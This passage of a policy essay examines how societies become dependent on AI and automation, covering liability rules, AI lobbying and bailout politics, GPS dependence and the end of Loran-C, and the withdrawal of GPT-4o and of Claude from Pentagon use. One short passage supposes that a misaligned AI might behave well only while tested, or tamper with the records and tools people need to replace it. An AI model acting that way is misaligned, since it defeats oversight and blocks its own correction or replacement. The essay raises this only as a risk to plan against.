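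In both studies the hospital already used the AI, so they can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who worked without one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included such a doctor. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When the scan showed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if the description did not mention AI, 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

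These jurors did not hold working without AI against the radiologist, though they might have if a lawyer had told them that other hospitals used it. They were much harsher on a radiologist who had an AI and wrongly overruled it. Based on these figures, if the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds that a hospital missed, the hospital would lose a larger share of its missed-bleed cases than a hospital without AI. It would presumably miss fewer bleeds, so it could still lose fewer cases in total.

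Liability may therefore make hospitals hesitate to install AI and, once they have installed it, make their doctors reluctant to disagree with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026): "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Telling jurors about the AI's mistakes can make them more lenient towards the doctor. Brown University reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

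### Mandates by statute

Legislators can require automation without waiting for a lawsuit. Since July 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars. In the United States, state laws made hospitals test newborns for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, soon after Robert Guthrie found a cheap way to detect it.

Neither mandate does much to weaken people's ability to do the work themselves. Drivers still brake for themselves many times on every trip, and the newborn test finds a disorder in babies who have no symptoms for a doctor to notice. A mandate to use diagnostic AI would weaken doctors' skills if the AI took over readings that give them practice.

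A carmaker can't drop a system the law requires on its own, even if it finds a fault that regulators don't yet acknowledge. But when legislators lift the requirement, they lift it for every company at once. If they also ban the faulty system, no company has to give up the automation while its rivals keep it.

### Laws that require a human

Other laws limit what AI may do. Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other qualified clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary. Illinois prohibited AI therapy in August 2025 (AJMC, 2026). But in October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to dismiss workers.

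The broadest rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

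These laws protect human skill to very different degrees. Under the Illinois ban, therapists keep treating patients themselves. Under the California insurance law, an AI can still prepare the case for a doctor to decide. The AI Act also requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but someone can be competent to oversee a system without being able to do the work it does.

American aviation regulations have long made the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, yet most of the airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested made errors when they had to navigate without the computer. The law may even discourage pilots from taking over. According to a 1983 legal article quoted by Froomkin and colleagues, a court may infer negligence from a pilot's switch to manual control in a crisis.

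A required signature can therefore make someone responsible for the work without keeping them able to do it. The signature may become a formality, as many silent approvals were at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Another experiment with mock jurors suggests a better arrangement, in which radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State Health News reports that 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after.

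Reading the scan before the AI does takes more time, but it gives radiologists practice at diagnosing without help. The lower risk of losing a lawsuit gives hospitals a reason to pay for that time. Radiologists who know that the AI will look next may still rush the first reading, so a rule could require them to record their own finding before they see the AI's. Hospitals could then check whether their radiologists' unaided readings were getting worse, and auditors could compare the human diagnoses with the AI's.

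## Political and financial interests that protect embedded AI

Legislators can repeal a rule that requires AI, or order everyone to stop using a faulty system, but the people who earn a living from the system will try to dissuade them. More people usually come to depend on the system for income as its use grows, so a withdrawal that nobody would have opposed in the first year may have powerful opponents by the tenth.

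### How a system gains defenders

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government contract for an AI system earns its supplier 50 million a year, while the system's errors cost ten million taxpayers 10 each, or 100 million in total. The supplier can afford to spend several million a year to keep the contract. A taxpayer who stands to lose 10 has little reason even to write a letter, and would benefit anyway if others campaigned.

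Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), argued that a policy can create the groups that later defend it. People plan their lives around a benefit they receive, and it gives them a reason to organise. His *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compared attempts by Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan to cut social programmes. Britain's earnings-related state pension started only in 1978, and Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986, when few people had retired on it. Social Security, the American public pension, was decades older and much harder to cut. The two cases also differed in that many British workers could move to private pensions.

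People who have never used AI can still have a financial interest in protecting it. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia alone made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the share index in which tens of millions of Americans hold their retirement savings, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). A government decision that sharply reduced demand for AI would cost these savers money, even if the decision was right.

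### What the industry spends on politics

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the higher total in its headline comes from a watchdog group and that the companies use different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

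Election spending was much larger and went mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) said it aimed to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. An offshoot campaigns for federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

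The industry was divided, however. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Spending more did not reliably win elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, for and against Alex Bores, who had designed the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. As voters turned against AI, both networks largely stayed out of close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested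 general elections.

NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Olson's theory can account for some of this. The burdens of a data centre fall on the people who live next to it, so they have a strong reason to organise. Taxpayers who each lose a little to a faulty AI system are much harder to mobilise.

An industry also needs less influence to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block a law that would make every company give up an AI system at once. An agency can usually cancel its own AI contract without a new law, which gives lobbyists fewer chances to stop it. The lobbying topics that Infobae lists include child safety, export controls and cybersecurity tests, but none concerns keeping a particular AI system in service. The companies'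 spending therefore shows that they have resources to fight a withdrawal, but it is only weak evidence that they would.

### Too big to fail

In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and financial firms largely stopped lending to each other. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed large amounts of other firms' debt. Congress then authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. A firm is "too big to fail" if the government can be expected to rescue it because its disorderly collapse would do far more damage than a rescue would cost.

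Besides being large, the company must do work that no one else could quickly take over, and other firms must be exposed to its losses. Regulators use similar criteria, along with complexity and cross-border business, to identify the banks that need the strictest supervision.

The expectation of a government rescue lowers a firm's borrowing costs even if the rescue never comes. Suppose lenders see a 5% chance each year that a firm will default, and would lose 60% of their money if it did. They will want about 3% a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they see a 50% chance that the government would step in, 1.5% is enough, and a firm with 50 billion of debt saves 750 million a year. It can then borrow more and grow larger, which makes a rescue more likely.

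AI investment is large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that by October Meta was spending more cash than its business brought in. But a large fall in share prices is less dangerous than a bank failure, because shareholders have no right to demand their money back. Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion of market value in less than two weeks that November. The loss made households poorer, but it did not by itself leave any bank unable to pay its depositors.

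Debt connects firms more dangerously, and AI companies have borrowed heavily from and through each other. A chipmaker may invest in a customer, which then borrows more to buy the chipmaker's chips. In a column opposing bailouts, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Horowitz also estimates that Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees.

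Investors do not seem to expect the government to rescue every AI company. According to Horowitz, insuring $100 of debt owed by CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, cost about $13 a year. If lenders would recover 40% after a default, a common assumption, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because part of the price compensates the insurer for taking the risk. Still, lenders who counted on a government rescue would not pay so much for protection.

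AI developers come closest to failing the test on substitutes. Customers can choose among several advanced models, though a hospital or agency that has built its procedures around one may need months to switch. Chips are harder to replace. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that 97% of high-end chips are made in Taiwan. A bankrupt AI company could also keep running its data centres while a court reorganised its debts or found a buyer, whereas a bank can lose its deposits within days. The data centres could keep running only if customers paid at least what the service costs to run.

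Nvidia and the firms that finance data centres therefore fit the idea of "too big to fail" better than any single AI developer. The government may still want to rescue a developer for military reasons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes Bessent as calling American AI laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI and saying "There's no turning back on this."

### From "no bailout" to the Nvidia affair

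OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, started a public argument over federal support for the company on 5 November 2025, when she said it wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its infrastructure (Newsio, 2025). A government guarantee would make loans cheaper because taxpayers would cover the lenders' losses. Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

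The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that "if one fails, others will take its place". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that OpenAI had also asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres. A tax incentive lowers a company's costs whether or not it is in trouble, so it isn't a bailout, but taxpayers still pay part of the cost.

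Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House later that month to ask whether it planned to support AI companies. In a further letter, published in January 2026, she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while seeking to pass the cost of failure to the public (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). By October, House progressives had drafted a resolution against rescuing firms hurt by a collapse in AI, as Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

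In November 2026 the government intervened at Nvidia without spending public money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left after a personal scandal that raised questions about chip exports to China. President Trump pressed for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, days after saying it did not intend to. AP's *Trump says ‘I believe my intervention was very important’* quotes Trump as saying the country needed Huang for the success of "the American Economy". Nvidia was highly profitable and did not need saving from bankruptcy, so the former labour secretary Robert Reich went further than the evidence when he said Huang and Nvidia had been deemed too big to fail. But the affair shows a president treating one AI company's fortunes as a national interest.

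Trump then said he might want the government to own part of Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported that he had taken no action by 1 December and that Bessent argued the company did not need government aid. The government already had stakes in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July, Altman had reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits, but restricting AI would then reduce the value of the government's own shares.

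Government help can also be less visible. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They count a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as covert because it would make data centres easier to build. The label is debatable, since governments ease rules for healthy industries too. Either way, every data centre built with such help adds owners and lenders who would lose money if AI were withdrawn.

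### Saving a company without saving its model

Rescuing an AI company would protect its lenders and perhaps its staff, but it would not necessarily keep any of its models in use. AI companies routinely retire models, even when some users campaign to keep them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

Dependence on AI for a function may become entrenched regardless of which company supplies it. If the tax office's supplier goes bankrupt, the office can buy another company's AI to check its returns, but the inspectors do not come back and the rebuild cost R does not change. If Sacks is right that other firms would replace a failed one, that is good news for taxpayers, but it also means that a company's failure would do little to end dependence on AI.

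Whether a fault is confined to one model or shared by all the available models affects who would resist withdrawing AI. If only one model has the fault, the supplier's competitors have good reason to publicise it and offer a replacement. If all the models share it, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, every supplier would lose business from a return to human work, and customers used to the savings may side with the suppliers.

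### Planning for a supplier's failure

After 2008, American law required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills. A plan sets out how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue, including which parts could be sold and which services must keep running. Regulators can reject a plan that is not credible and restrict the bank's business if it fails to fix the plan. In 2016 they found the plans of five large American banks not credible.

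Even an approved plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over with government support, because they feared that following the plan could set off a wider crisis. The American rules that require such plans cover banks and certain other financial companies, but not AI developers.

The EU also supervises technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier does not address a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using its service. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, though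 banks often use such models through those cloud services.

Britain's regime started in the same month as the EU's. It lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers, which must then prepare for disruptions and for an orderly end to their services. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and a committee of MPs urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

The EU act also requires each financial firm to have a tested exit plan for any outside technology that supports an important function. The firm can plan to move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could therefore comply by naming a second AI company. This would protect the bank if the first company went bankrupt, but not if both companies' models had the same fault. To prepare for a shared fault, the bank would need to know which of its staff can still assess a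 loan without AI, and how many loans they could handle in a day.

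## Satellite navigation and timing as a dependence that was never undone

Banks, phone companies and electricity grids already depend on satellite navigation, most often the American Global Positioning System (GPS), which gives anyone with a receiver their position and the exact time. Naming a second supplier would not end this dependence. In 2001 a government study warned the United States against relying on GPS alone. The country shut down the most obvious backup in 2010, and by December 2026 it still had no national replacement.

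### What the satellites supply

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time along with its own position. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the delay before a signal arrives gives the distance to the satellite. The cheap clock in a phone can't measure that delay accurately. A receiver therefore has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Solving for the clock error also gives the receiver the correct time, and many organisations use the signals only for that.

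5G base stations use satellite timing to make thousands of devices transmit in turn without interfering, according to *Cutting-edge timing technology to protect vital services*, a British government press release from March 2026. Grid operators use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant places. Financial firms use it to put trades in order, and European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the international time standard.

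Phone companies chose GPS largely because it was cheap. The Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) put the price of a good GPS timing unit at well under $10,000, compared with $40,000 to $60,000 for a caesium atomic clock. The signal has been free to civilians since the system began. People who pay by card or make a call never see the timing unit, and even the company running the network may have bought it inside a larger piece of equipment. The Volpe Center wrote that the presence of GPS in such systems was "not readily apparent".

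People navigated with maps before GPS and could do so again. But nobody can keep time to a microsecond by hand, so any backup for timing has to be other equipment.

### The warning and the end of Loran

The Volpe Center is a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. The department released the centre's report on 10 September 2001, more than three years after a presidential directive called for one. Security concerns delayed it for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001).

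GPS signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position or time (spoofing). The Volpe Center concluded that some critical uses could not safely depend on GPS alone, even though it considered the most serious consequences very unlikely. It reported that the spare clocks in telephone exchanges could keep good time for a week to a month without GPS, and power companies told its researchers that they saw no need for a backup.

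The main candidate for a backup was Loran-C, a network of ground stations descended from a system the Allies used in the Second World War. Its signals were far stronger than those of GPS, which made them much harder to jam. A receiver could get its position from three stations, or the time from one. The Volpe Center advised the government to keep modernising Loran-C until it had decided whether to use the system as a backup. In 2006 a panel led by Bradford Parkinson, the first chief architect of GPS, unanimously recommended finishing the upgrade, known as eLoran, and keeping it for 20 years.

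The Obama administration considered Loran-C obsolete and said it had very few users. Congress allowed its termination in October 2009, and the Coast Guard began shutting it down the following February, according to the US government's page *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. The Coast Guard expected to save $190 million over five years.

Europe followed. Britain had set up a trial eLoran service for ships at ports on its east coast. The service relied on stations in neighbouring countries, and France and Norway closed theirs at the end of 2015. The one remaining British transmitter could still send the time, but ships could no longer get a position from it.

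### The timing error of January 2016

On 26 January 2016 the US Air Force took the oldest GPS satellite out of service. A fault in the ground software then led other satellites to broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. Chronos, a British timing company, counted 15 satellites with the error, and its customers' equipment raised alarms for about 12 hours. The error disrupted digital radio broadcasts in Britain, and emergency services in parts of North America reportedly had trouble with their radios.

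The error was in the correction that converts GPS time to the international standard. Receivers do not need this correction to calculate a position, so drivers and pilots noticed nothing. An error of 13 microseconds in the measured delay from a single satellite would have made the calculated distance to that satellite wrong by almost four kilometres.

The damage was small, partly because many networks had spare clocks. But a spare clock helps only once something has detected a problem with the main signal. That day the satellites kept broadcasting as usual, and equipment that could not check the time used the wrong one. Bainbridge had this kind of failure in mind when she asked for automatic systems that fail obviously.

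### What an outage would cost

The best-known American estimate of the loss from a 30-day GPS outage is more than $1 billion a day, from O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues' *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019). The research institute RTI conducted the study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawing on nearly 200 experts, surveys of surveyors and smartphone users, and economic models. The loss would be 50% higher in April and May, when American farmers use GPS for planting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report US Would See 1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (2019).

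The total depends on whether other countries' satellites fail too and how quickly each industry could go back to older technology, as RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* points out. The ten industries it covers, listed in RTI International's *New report reveals economic benefits private sector use GPS*, include farming, finance and shipping, but not aviation.

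The British government puts the cost of losing satellite navigation at £1.4 billion for one day and £7.64 billion for a week. These figures appear in its national space strategy, excerpted in *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. The figure for a week is less than seven times the figure for a day, presumably because people would adapt or catch up on postponed work.

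RTI says the daily loss far outweighs the cost of building backups. But the value of a backup, like that of a utility's hand-operated switches, depends on how often people will need it. Britain has committed £248 million to a National Timing Centre and £71 million to eLoran, a total of £319 million. Suppose the chance of a week-long national outage is 1% a year and the backups would prevent half of the damage. They would then save an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × £7.64 billion, or about £38 million a year, and recover their cost in a little over eight years, ignoring running costs. If the chance is 0.1% a year, recovering the cost would take more than 80 years, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

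The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge the closure of Loran-C. The closure saves $38 million a year, so it would take 26 years to save as much as RTI estimates one day without GPS would lose. The United States has had no national GPS outage since 2010, so the closure has probably saved it several hundred million dollars. If GPS had failed, Loran-C would have helped only the few users who had receivers for it.

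A failure of one satellite system might also do much less damage than these figures suggest. In July 2019 Europe's system, Galileo, stopped working for about six days, and hardly any users noticed because their receivers also used GPS. But all the satellite systems send weak signals on similar frequencies, so a jammer can block several at once. A severe solar storm could disrupt them all.

### Interference in Europe and the Middle East

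Local interference is already common near wars. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Many were in the Middle East, where false positions have set off warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots who often hear these false warnings may start to ignore them.

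In the spring of 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because of GPS interference. The airport had no suitable landing procedure that worked without satellites, and flights resumed once it introduced one. The airport could restore this fallback quickly because the aircraft could already use ground-based radio aids.

RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers have identified 22 places around the world where ships frequently meet interference. It adds that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the United States. RNTF has strong reason to stress the danger, but it still presents interference mainly as a future risk for Americans.

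### Who is building a backup

Britain has funded its plans for backups to satellite navigation and timing, but does not yet have a working service. Its 2023 policy framework "came without substantive funding", as the science minister admitted three years later (McDonald (2026), in *Science Minister speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*). In November 2025, *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £155 million, including £71 million to begin work on eLoran. The government added £180 million for the National Timing Centre in March 2026. The centre will use atomic clocks on the ground and send the time by radio, internet and fibre. McDonald expects it to have an initial capability in 2027.

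eLoran is further behind. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) proposed a first service by early 2028 and a full one by 2030, though it said these dates were not a firm commitment. In his speech of 26 November 2026, McDonald said only that the government had "engaged industry" on eLoran. The armed forces have meanwhile ordered a portable version under a £6 million contract, according to *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech*.

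South Korea never closed its Loran stations. It has accused North Korea of repeated jamming since 2010, and in 2016 hundreds of its fishing boats returned to port early because their GPS had failed. When the government began upgrading the stations to eLoran, it could build on sites and staff it already had. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also kept Loran running, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

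In December 2018, the US Congress passed a law telling the Secretary of Transportation to provide a land-based backup for GPS timing. The law, reproduced on the archived government page *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, makes this duty "subject to the availability of appropriations". The department tested technologies from 11 companies and reported in 2021 that no single technology met every need. Congress then widened the law to allow systems that are not land-based, as a satellite timing supplier announced in the PR Newswire release *Legislation amends NTRSA and secures U.S. Government funding for PNT services*. The department has since paid for some trials but has not built a national system.

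The armed forces are developing their own alternatives to GPS, but GAO found in October 2026 that this work was fragmented among the services, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented*. The Defense Department cancelled its new GPS ground control system in 2026 after years of delay and decided to modernise the existing one.

A private backup faces a different obstacle. Mariam Sorond's company has asked regulators to let it use part of the 900 MHz radio band for a ground-based system. Toll operators, railways, shops and airlines already have equipment in that band and need assurance that it will keep working. Sorond argues in *America Has No GPS Backups* that everyone can share the band, but her company would profit from the plan. Whoever is right, the rebuild cost R can rise because others start using the space that a fallback would need. Mathur-Ashton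 (2026) reported in *Conservative Groups Push For Ground-Based Navigation Tech* that campaigners were still pressing the administration to support ground-based systems in November 2026.

### Why the gap persisted

A company that sells a backup has to compete with a signal that is free and works almost every day. With few buyers for the service, manufacturers have little reason to make receivers, and without receivers the backup is useless in an emergency. The Volpe Center anticipated this problem and urged the government to announce promptly if it wanted to keep Loran-C, so that manufacturers would develop equipment for it. The government left the question open for years, then cited the small number of users as a reason to close the system.

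Nobody bears the whole risk, either. A phone company that loses its time signal loses some revenue, but it does not cover the losses when card payments and ambulance calls fail as a result. Responsibility within government is also unclear. A 2015 bill would have made the Secretary of Defense responsible for a backup, but under the 2018 law the responsibility went to the Secretary of Transportation. Yet the main users of precise time include phone networks, power grids and banks. The Coast Guard paid for Loran-C out of its own budget and would have received little credit for keeping a bank's computers synchronised.

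A backup is also useful only in a crisis, while cutting it saves money in the first year. If the chance of a serious outage is 1% a year, an official who serves four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before one happens.

Dependence on GPS was welcome, since nobody involved wanted people to stop using it. The decision to close the fallback was doubtful. Officials knew of an alternative, had been advised to keep it, and could have done so for a modest sum, so the closure comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis would call an avoidable error. Whether it was one depends on the unknown chance of an outage.

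### The beacons that stayed

American aviation, by contrast, kept a backup for GPS. In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to phase out all its existing navigation aids by 2010 and rely on GPS. It later decided to keep about 590 of its 896 VOR beacons, radio stations that show pilots their direction from a known point. If GPS fails over the mainland United States, the remaining beacons should let a suitably equipped aircraft reach an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 km) and land there without satellites.

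The FAA could make this choice more easily than the government could save Loran-C. It runs the beacons and is responsible for the safety of the flights that need them, and most airliners already carried the receivers. It also set the modest goal of landing aircraft safely, without promising that normal traffic could continue, so it can save money by closing about a third of the beacons.

The beacons help only if pilots can still navigate by them, and most of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested made errors without the computer.

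Railways had a simpler reason not to rely on GPS alone: trains go through tunnels. The Volpe Center described train control systems that combined GPS with wheel sensors, digital maps and signals from the track. When a fallback is needed several times a day, the operator soon notices if it breaks.

### Finding the way without a satellite

GPS may also weaken people's sense of direction. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

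The follow-up makes it less likely that people with poor spatial memory simply chose to use GPS more, and the heavy users had not reported a worse sense of direction to begin with. But the sample was only 13 people. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect only a large effect and tends to exaggerate any effect it finds. The researchers also didn't assign the drivers to use or avoid GPS, so something else, such as a change in health or in where they drove, could have affected both their GPS use and their memory.

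Some organisations are restoring these skills. Finnish soldiers are relearning how to navigate with paper maps, according to Sorond, and the US Navy is teaching celestial navigation again. Soldiers who can read a map can find a bridge without satellites, but their army's radios may still depend on satellites to keep accurate time.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Dependence on AI can be hidden in the same way. A company may buy a payroll or security service without knowing which AI model it runs on, and two suppliers may use the same model. An old procedure can also disappear as Loran-C did, because few people use it and its cost appears in the budget every year.

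Dependence on GPS should be easier to reverse than dependence on AI in one respect. The fallback for GPS is mostly equipment, which can be manufactured, whereas a tax office that stopped using AI would need experienced inspectors. Britain can return to eLoran more than ten years after its trial ended because the physics has not changed, other countries kept similar stations running, and companies can build new transmitters from known designs.

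It is also much easier to tell whether GPS is wrong than whether an AI is. GPS supplies two measurements and does not replace anyone's judgement. An engineer can check the time against an independent atomic clock and the position against a surveyed point. An AI's decision about a loan or a tax return often has no such reference.

GPS has no goals. The faulty time signal of 2016 was the same whether or not anyone was checking it, and the satellites could not try to stop engineers from building a backup. People who jam or spoof the signals do have goals, but they are outsiders, and their transmitters cannot affect an independent clock on the ground. A misaligned AI, by contrast, might behave well only during tests, or interfere with the records and tools that people would need to replace it.

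## Withdrawing an AI system that people already depend on

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI systems that people relied on. Those people could switch to another AI or do the work themselves, but only doing it themselves restores a human fallback.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o and preferred its warmth.

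The protest continued online under the name Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described what GPT-4o had been like to use, a similar share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 10% concerned users' rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business", while others wrote as if they had lost a trusted colleague.

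OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that most use had by then shifted to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates how many people were attached to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If the company counted all users, the share among subscribers must have been higher.

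The second attempt succeeded after OpenAI had spent six months making its newer models warmer and better at creative work. Most users therefore moved to another AI from the same company, and the episode provides little evidence about whether they could have worked without one.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department took much longer to remove Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved for its classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products.

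That deadline would have fallen on 27 August. A March memo moved it to 2 September and an April memo moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Commanders could request exemptions only for critical missions "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

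Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some staff were delaying the move away from Claude because they were still using it to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which runs the Maven platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, had built parts of it with Claude and would have to rebuild them. Other contractors first had to find out which of their suppliers' products relied on Claude.

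*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. The department announced on 5 October, more than seven months after Hegseth's order, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (carried by MyJoyOnline in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had already switched.

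Most of the work went to other AI models. The department signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He was responsible for the change, so he had reason to present it favourably. Only a little work is known to have returned to people. One official told Air Force Times that staff were searching some large datasets by hand in Excel.

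Going back to human analysts for everything would have been far harder. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that had once taken analysts days. As in the software company that He and colleagues studied, the workload had grown along with the automation. Without AI, the military would have had to use many more analysts or consider far fewer targets.

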